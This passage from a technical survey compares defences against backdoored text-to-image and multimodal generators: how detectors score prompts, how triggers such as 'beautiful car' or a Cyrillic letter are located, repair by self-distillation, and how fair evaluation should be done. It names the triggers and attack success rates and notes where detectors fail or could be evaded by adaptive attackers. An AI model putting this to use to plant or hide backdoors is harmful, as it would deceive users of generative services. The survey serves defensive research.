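where $d_r$ is the length of the vector. The detector averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole process would hide a brief disturbance.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts per attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Detection accuracy was 98.2% for Rickrolling's Cyrillic "o", 98.5% for EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" and 98.2% for "cool car", the trigger of a backdoored LoRA adapter. The ordinary words were no harder to detect than the Cyrillic letter. Against BadT2I, combining all three signals raised accuracy to 99%, from 63.5% with attention alone.

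These figures may be too optimistic for other settings, because the older detectors also did unusually well in this study. T2IShield's accuracy on EvilEdit was 85.3%, compared with about 50% in both the NaviT2I and *Backdoor Sentinel* tests. NaviT2I reached 94.8%, compared with 71.7% in its developers' own tests. This study used a different prompt collection and a slightly different base model, but it does not show which change made detection easier. The new method's lead over T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I on the same prompts is better evidence than its absolute scores.

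*Backdoor Sentinel* uses a simpler detector, which measures how much the predicted noise changes from one step to the next and compares this with the normal range for that step, estimated from 500 harmless prompts. An auditor needs only a log of the predicted noise, so a company can keep its weights secret. Again, detection was least accurate for backdoors that replace one object, at 74.4% for EvilEdit and 74.9% for the DreamBooth attack, compared with 93.8% for a one-token BadT2I trigger.

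### Structure and meaning as triggers

*Dynamic Attention Analysis* tests detection of the attack by Zhang and colleagues that uses sentence structure as its trigger. Against this attack, the simple version of T2IShield had an F1 score of only 0.7% but an AUROC of 94.1%. The attention maps therefore differed between triggered and harmless prompts, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A defender cannot easily correct the threshold without examples of the attack.

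*Dynamic Attention Analysis* proposes a detector that tracks the token marking the end of the prompt, whose attention changes more slowly when a trigger is present. The detector reached an F1 score of 66.7% on the structural trigger and an AUROC of 97.5%.

NaviT2I describes an attempt to plant a backdoor in the denoiser that responded to a writing style, using prompts rewritten in biblical English. The backdoor worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and misfired on 16.3% of ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the denoiser may be poor at picking up such features, but the semantic attack of 2026 shows that it can learn a trigger defined by meaning. Chen and colleagues found that existing detectors identified only 2% to 25.8% of prompts containing their semantic triggers.

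### Why most alarms would be false

Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, whereas a real service receives hardly any triggered ones. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of harmless prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0019$$

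where $\pi$ is the share of triggered prompts, $R$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain the trigger. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.01%.

No detector described here has demonstrated a rate close to that. NaviT2I sets its threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts, which would flag 11.5% of them if the scores followed a normal distribution. The *BlackMirror* tests measured an average rate of 9.3% for NaviT2I. Small test sets are part of the problem, because even a detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts could have a true rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million.

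Blocking every flagged prompt would thus annoy far more users than it protected. A defender who wants to find the trigger can tolerate more mistakes, because flagged prompts can be analysed together. If 100 prompts contain "beautiful car" and the detector flags 95 of them, the phrase stands out against the five expected from false alarms alone. This works only if people use the trigger often enough and false alarms are spread fairly evenly over different phrases. The "motorcycle store" example suggests that false alarms may not be spread this evenly.

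### From an alarm to the trigger

T2IShield finds the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt. It generates a picture from the first half and compares it with the one generated from the full prompt. If their CLIP similarity is above a threshold, it continues with that half, and otherwise it tries the second. The search ends when one token remains. If neither half reproduces the original picture, T2IShield treats the alarm as false. The best threshold, 0.85, gave an F1 score of 86.4% for locating triggers.

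The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3080, so checking the 50,000 alarms in the example would take almost 23 days on one card.

Halving works poorly for phrases. The search has to end with one token, but neither "beautiful" nor "car" produces the Chow Chow by itself. When the search separates the two words, it finds the target in neither half and wrongly treats the alarm as false. Attacks that change only one object cause a second problem, because half a prompt produces a different background, and this lowers the similarity even if the target is still there. These two effects probably explain why Xu and colleagues measured F1 scores for halving of 9.4% on the personalisation attack and 0% on EvilEdit. On the same prompts, GrainPS scored 87.5% and 83.6%.

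Li and colleagues keep the prompt whole and replace one word at a time with a word that adds little meaning, such as "this" or "with". If the anomaly score drops sharply, the replaced word probably belongs to the trigger. They use several replacements and take the median, in case one of them affects the picture. The method identified every token of the trigger in 98.5% of prompts with a multi-word trigger, 96% of those with a special character and 89.2% of those with the sentence "I like this photo." T2IShield again did much better in these tests than in Xu and colleagues' tests, so these figures warrant the same caution as the detection results.

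### Repair by self-distillation

Once the trigger is known, a defender can use a backdoored model's own outputs to correct it, because the model still generates the right image when the trigger is absent. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues do this in SKD-CAG (self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance). Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, and in SKD-CAG both are the same backdoored model. The teacher receives a prompt such as "a dog on a bench", the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added, and training changes the denoiser until the two outputs agree. The defender needs neither a clean model nor the original training images.

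Let $\hat\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{trig}}$ be the noise predictions for the prompt without and with the trigger. The first loss term is their mean squared difference, where $m$ is the number of values in each prediction:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{m}\lVert \hat\epsilon_{\text{clean}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{trig}}\rVert_2^2$$

The second term does the same for the cross-attention maps of the $N$ tokens, each with $S$ image positions:

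$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_i^{\text{clean}} - M_i^{\text{trig}}\rVert_F^2$$

The total loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{attn}}$$

and $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the best accuracy. The attention term needs one extra decision, because the trigger has no map in the teacher's prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which reduces it towards zero; and the map of a random word put in the trigger's place.

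They tested the method on the same two BadT2I backdoors they had used to test fine-tuning on triggered prompts. The table gives the percentage of the 100 test pictures that no longer showed the target.

| Repair | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
| Self-distillation without the attention term | 97% | 90% |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 85% |
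| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 93% |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 76% |

The best results, 100% and 93%, come from different variants, so a defender who does not know the target would have to choose one in advance. The black image is the safer choice. The attention term may add little, because plain self-distillation is within three pictures of the best variant on both backdoors, and with 100 prompts a difference that small could be chance. The random-word variant shows that a bad attention target clearly does harm.

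The advantage over concept erasure is much larger. Concept erasure also lowered an automatic image-quality score on the patch model from 0.65 to 0.58, while the black-image variant raised it to 0.71. Spatial attention unlearning (2025) is a related method for known triggers. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, it unlearns the trigger by comparing the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts.

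### When the trigger is part of the request

Self-distillation trains the model until

$$\tilde G(x\oplus t,\epsilon) \approx \tilde G(x,\epsilon)$$

Making the model draw the same picture with and without the trigger $t$ is the right goal only if a clean model would do so too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues explicitly assume this, since most published triggers are unrelated to the rest of the prompt. The assumption holds well enough for a trigger such as a zero-width space.

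It does not hold for "a beautiful car parked by the sea". Without the trigger phrase, the teacher receives little more than "parked by the sea" and draws an empty seafront. The student then learns to draw the same seafront for the full prompt. The Chow Chow no longer appears, so the attack's measured success rate would fall to zero, but the model has also learned to ignore a request for a beautiful car. The training never includes the correct target, a picture of a car by the sea.

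A defender could give the teacher a synonym, such as "a lovely automobile parked by the sea". This should work for the Textual Inversion version. It may fail against EvilEdit, which drew a zebra even for "pretty neko", because the teacher's pictures could then contain the target too.

Concept editing has the same difficulty, and the usual measures can hide it. In *T2IShield*, Wang and colleagues repaired located triggers by editing the model so that each trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. ReFACT, an editing method that changes the text encoder, cut the average ASR over 16 triggers from 97% to 1%, and from 100% to 0% for "latte" and "coffee". The paper also measured how closely the repaired model's pictures resembled normal ones, but the normal ones came from prompts without the trigger, so a model that can no longer draw a latte can still score well.

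*Backdoor Sentinel* repairs the backdoored model using correct pictures from a second model. The defender starts with a prompt that the detector has flagged and does not need to know which words are the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording and add scenery or style. For each version, the backdoored model generates a bad picture, and a reference model that draws the flagged prompt correctly generates a good one. For "a beautiful car", the reference picture shows a car, so the defender can remove the dog produced by the backdoor and keep the car.

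The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{repair}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\cos(\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}},\hat\epsilon_{\text{bad}})$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{bad}}$ are the repaired model's predictions for noisy versions of the good and the bad picture, both with the triggered prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the good one. The first part is the normal denoising loss. The second, with $\lambda = 0.1$, pushes the two predictions in different directions to disrupt the denoising path that leads to the target. Training covers only the range of denoising steps where the detector found anomalies, and takes 50 updates with two samples each.

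The table compares this with UCE, used here to make the trigger act like an empty prompt. FID here measures the distance to the reference model's pictures on ordinary prompts.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, UCE | ASR, *Backdoor Sentinel* | FID before | FID, UCE | FID, *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | 39.27 | 128.50 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.67 | 46.62 |
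| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 0.6% | 4% | 36.28 | 112.40 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth type | 92.9% | 91.4% | 2% | 54.80 | 73.27 | 35.11 |

The EvilEdit results show why the reference pictures matter. UCE achieved the lower attack success rate, but it roughly tripled the FID on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues explain that EvilEdit had already tied "beautiful dog" to a zebra, so erasing the phrase could not restore its link to a dog.

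Restricting training to particular denoising steps mainly saves time. Against the BadT2I sentence trigger, 50 updates spread over all steps left an ASR of 41.8%, but 200 reduced it to 0.3%, with a somewhat higher FID.

In these tests, the reference model was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the attacker had modified. A user who has such a copy could use it instead of repairing the suspect model, unless the suspect model contains something worth keeping, such as a company's own fine-tuning. Training on the reference model's pictures might erode what the user wants to keep, and an FID that improves with similarity to the reference would not reveal the loss. The researchers also repaired a backdoored SDXL with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the reference can be an older and weaker model, but it must be able to draw what the prompt describes. If the flagged prompt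 is for a picture of the user's own dog, no public model can supply it, and the user has to provide photographs.

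## Combining the defences and testing them fairly

A defender who does not know the trigger and has no trusted reference model may have to combine several imperfect defences. This can work because the defences fail on different triggers. Canonicalisation removes a Cyrillic "o" but leaves "beautiful car" unchanged. PEPPER's rewriting avoids the Textual Inversion backdoor triggered by "beautiful car" but usually fails on "latte coffee". UFID, which looks for images that stay similar when the prompt changes, catches "latte coffee" but does poorly on "beautiful car".

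### What each step needs and when it runs

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act on the training, the finished model or the input. A defender with access to all three could arrange them as follows:

| Step | When it runs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or randomise the data | during training | control of the training and its data |
| Purification fine-tuning | once, before the model goes into use | model weights and clean image–caption pairs |
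| Canonicalise | on every prompt | the prompt only |
| Screen | on every prompt | generated pictures (UFID) or model weights (T2IShield, NaviT2I) |
| Rewrite | on flagged prompts, or on all | the prompt and a language model |

Fine-tuning comes before screening because it changes the internal activity that many detectors measure. The defender would have to retrain the detector of Li and colleagues after fine-tuning, for example. Canonicalisation comes next because it takes little compute and removes the triggers that a character table can catch, so the detector doesn't have to examine them. Screening should come before rewriting because a rewrite may hide the signs of a backdoor without disabling it.

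A service can refuse a flagged prompt or rewrite it. Let $R$ be the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, $a_0$ the ASR without any defence and $a_P$ the ASR after rewriting. If the service rewrites only flagged prompts, and missed prompts activate the backdoor as often as the others, the overall rate is

$$\text{ASR} = (1-R)\,a_0 + R\,a_P$$

With $R = 0.95$ and $a_0 = 1$, the ASR is 5% if rewriting always works. If rewriting leaves an ASR of 81%, as PEPPER does for "latte coffee" in long prompts, the overall rate is 82%, and the service would do better to refuse. However, with rewriting, a false alarm gives the user a slightly different picture instead of none. No one seems to have published a test of the whole sequence.

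### PEPPER with T2IShield and UFID

Chew and colleagues tested two pairs of defences in the opposite order. PEPPER rewrote the prompt first, and T2IShield or UFID then worked on the result. The table gives the ASR measured with CLIP.

| Prompts | Trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER | PEPPER + T2IShield | PEPPER + UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | U+0585 | 67% | 16% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
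| Long | "latte coffee" | 100% | 95% | 0% | 81% | 52% | 9% |
| Long | "beautiful car" | 30% | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Long | "beautiful cat" | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Short | U+0585 | 100% | 71% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short | "latte coffee" | 97% | 66% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Short | "beautiful car" | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 27% | 99% | 32% | 30% | 30% |

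PEPPER provided nearly all of the protection against the Armenian letter and "beautiful car" triggers. Pairing defences helped most against "latte coffee". In long prompts, PEPPER and T2IShield together left an ASR of 52%, lower than with either alone.

Chew and colleagues conclude that adding PEPPER consistently improved the other defences, but two of the results for "latte coffee" are exceptions. Adding PEPPER raised the ASR from 0% to 9% for UFID on long prompts, and from 66% to 100% for T2IShield on short prompts. The rewritten prompts probably still activated the backdoor but were harder for the detectors to distinguish from normal prompts, which is a reason to screen the original wording as well.

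The choice of judge also affects the results. Chew and colleagues report that PEPPER and UFID together reduced the ASR to zero on all short prompts. This holds when GPT-4o is the judge, but CLIP detected the target in 30% of the "beautiful cat" images. For UFID alone on the same trigger, the ASR was 99% with CLIP and 11% with GPT-4o. Such a large gap is hard to explain, because UFID does not alter images and both judges had detected the target in every undefended image.

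### Refusing a prompt or restoring the picture

UFID scored 0% on "latte coffee" by rejecting the prompts, and a filter that refused every prompt would get the same score. Users got neither the attacker's picture nor the picture of coffee they had asked for.

When PEPPER and UFID were combined on the long "latte coffee" prompts, most of their success also came from refusals. UFID only rejects prompts, so the fall in attack success from 81% to 9% means it rejected about 72 prompts in every 100. At most 19 users in 100 can have received the picture they wanted, because PEPPER's rewriting had failed for the other 81.

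Refusal is a reasonable outcome when an attacker types the trigger to get forbidden content past a filter, but a poor one when a user just wants a picture of a latte. A test should therefore report how many triggered prompts lead to each of four outcomes: the attacker's target, a refusal, the requested picture, or some other wrong picture.

A defence that breaks the model can look perfect if only the ASR is measured, because a broken model doesn't produce the backdoor's targets either. When Lin and colleagues applied T2IShield's repair to five backdoored models, the ASR fell to 0% in every case, but the share of details that the models drew correctly on ordinary prompts also fell to 0%, from between 71% and 84%. A score of exactly zero on ordinary prompts for all five models suggests a faulty setting, since Chew and colleagues measured fairly normal FIDs with T2IShield.

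### Comparing with no defence

A low attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading if the attack rarely works even without the defence. On long prompts, EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" trigger succeeded 2% of the time without PEPPER and 3% with it.

A fair test must measure the attack's success rate with and without the defence, using the same prompts, judge and base model. Lin and colleagues found that the DreamBooth type of personalisation attack succeeded on 51.3% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 4.4% on version 2.0. The success rate of BadT2I's object version fell from 40.3% to 8.3%. A defence tested only on version 2.0 could therefore appear to stop an attack that rarely succeeds there even without a defence.

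The test also needs enough prompts. Chew and colleagues used 100 long captions. With that many, the difference between T2IShield's 40% on "beautiful car" and the 30% without a defence is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The rate at which a clean model generates the target matters most when the trigger describes the target. *BlackMirror* used "kitty" as a VillanDiffusion trigger with a cat as the target, and gives "kitty placed on the mantel" as a triggered prompt. Any working model would generate a cat from that prompt, so the judge has to look for the attacker's particular picture of a cat, or the test will count correct images as successful attacks.

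### Realistic prompts and faithful pictures

A fair test includes triggers that are ordinary words, and it makes them the subject of some prompts and a minor detail in others, in both short and long prompts. If the trigger is always a minor detail, as "latte coffee" is in Chew and colleagues' long prompts, a defence that deletes it will look harmless.

The pictures also have to match the request, which FID does not measure. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o to split each prompt into details and write a question about each one. For "Three black dogs running on the beach", the questions are whether the picture contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. Two positive answers out of four give a score of 50%. If a defence rewrites prompts, the questions should come from what the user typed, since a picture can match a bad rewrite perfectly. A test of a detector should also measure the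 share of harmless prompts it flags.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Chew and colleagues tested PEPPER against attacks published before it existed, so their results show how it performs against attacks not designed to evade it. They leave attacks adapted to PEPPER, such as backdoors that keep working in long prompts, to later research.

Attackers respond to published defences. Earlier defences rely on triggers that can be listed and attention maps that look alike, so Chen and colleagues designed their semantic backdoor to have neither. A detector can also fail on a new kind of attack. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang and colleagues report that the simple version of T2IShield had F1 scores of only 8% to 15% on their attack.

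An evaluation should assume that the attacker has read the defence's code and knows its thresholds, and should report the highest attack success rate such an attacker can reach. It can keep random choices made at generation time secret, but should then allow the attacker several attempts at each prompt.

### BackdoorDM as a shared benchmark

BackdoorDM, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, comes closest to a shared test. It includes nine attacks and four defences, but two of the defences are for models that take no prompts. The other two are T2IShield and the 2024 perturbation pipeline with only its synonym replacement switched on. The benchmark doesn't include canonicalisation or purification fine-tuning.

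Synonym replacement gave very uneven results on the attacks that turn dogs into cats:

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | accented "ô" | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I, object version | zero-width space | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| Personalisation, Textual Inversion type | "[V] dog" | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful dog" | 61.1% | 45.0% |

Lin and colleagues do not explain why BadT2I's ASR doubled. The program picks synonyms by the distance between word vectors, so it may sometimes have replaced "dog" with "cat", which put the attack's target in the prompt. Running the edited prompts through a clean model would show whether this happened.

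The benchmark also contradicts an earlier result. On VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" backdoor, synonym replacement raised the FID by 110 points, whereas the perturbation pipeline lowered it in the 2024 tests. Both used captions of celebrity faces but differed in their settings, which a shared benchmark should standardise.

BackdoorDM would be a good basis for comparing the three families if somebody added the missing defences and more symbol triggers. Testing only the "ô" trigger would make canonicalisation look useless, because lookalike mapping keeps the accent, even though canonicalisation reliably removes a Cyrillic "o".

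### Newer image models, video and editing

Nearly all of these results come from older versions of Stable Diffusion. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested three detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer as its denoiser. The attack was Rickrolling with a Cyrillic "o". All three detectors were less accurate than on version 1.5:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
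|---|---|---|
| UFID | 62.0% | 42.2% |
| NaviT2I | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| Li and colleagues' detector | 98.2% | 91.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues did not test canonicalisation, prompt perturbation or purification on this model. Lookalike mapping would have removed the trigger before it reached any encoder, so the result is weak evidence about triggers that are ordinary words.

Researchers have tested two of the three families on video. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked the video generators LaVie and Open-Sora with targets that unfold over several frames. When no defence was used, a vision-language model found the target in 80.5% to 96.4% of triggered videos. The ASR was still above 80% after up to 100 passes of fine-tuning on clean data. The clean set was a tenth the size of the training set. If the training set means the 1,000 clips used for the attack, the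 clean set contained only about 100 videos, so a larger one might work better.

Prompt perturbation failed too. The researchers inserted characters, swapped parts of the prompt and covered others with random strings. Light changes did not stop the attack, and heavier ones ruined the request before they stopped it. The researchers did not try rewriting the prompt with a language model, which might preserve more of the request. They also did not test canonicalisation, whose success would depend on the trigger, which the attack does not specify.

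Videos are also harder to judge because a single frame can look harmless. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that harmful content might be spread over time, it detected 52% of the backdoored videos when given 16 frames from each, but only 2% when given one.

Image-editing models take a picture as well as a prompt, so a trigger can be in either or both. In *TrojanEdit*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked four such models with a backdoor that needs both an exclamation mark in the prompt and a small white square in the picture. It succeeded 97.75% of the time on average when the target was a fixed image. Compressing the input picture or pruning up to 10% of the neurons left the success rate above 85%, and a method for reconstructing triggers also failed.

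Guo and colleagues tested none of the three types of defence, although a simple prompt filter might have worked. On one of the models, InstructPix2Pix, the backdoor never activated when the white square was present without the text trigger, exclamation marks. Deleting exclamation marks from prompts should therefore disable the backdoor on that model, but the same filter would fail if the text trigger were an ordinary word.

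Some newer generators, such as Liquid and Janus-Pro, are autoregressive rather than diffusion models, and produce text and pictures token by token with a single network. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Liquid that common words such as "cool" triggered, adding advertising or political symbols to the picture. The model then took this picture as input and generated text with the same message. Both the altered picture and the matching text appeared in 55% of generations.

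A picture of the target can activate this backdoor without any trigger in the prompt, so a prompt filter defends only against triggers in the text. Braun and colleagues instead propose training the model on the same image–caption pairs both from text to picture and from picture to text. This considerably reduced the attack's success and preserved the model's usefulness, but the defender must control the training.
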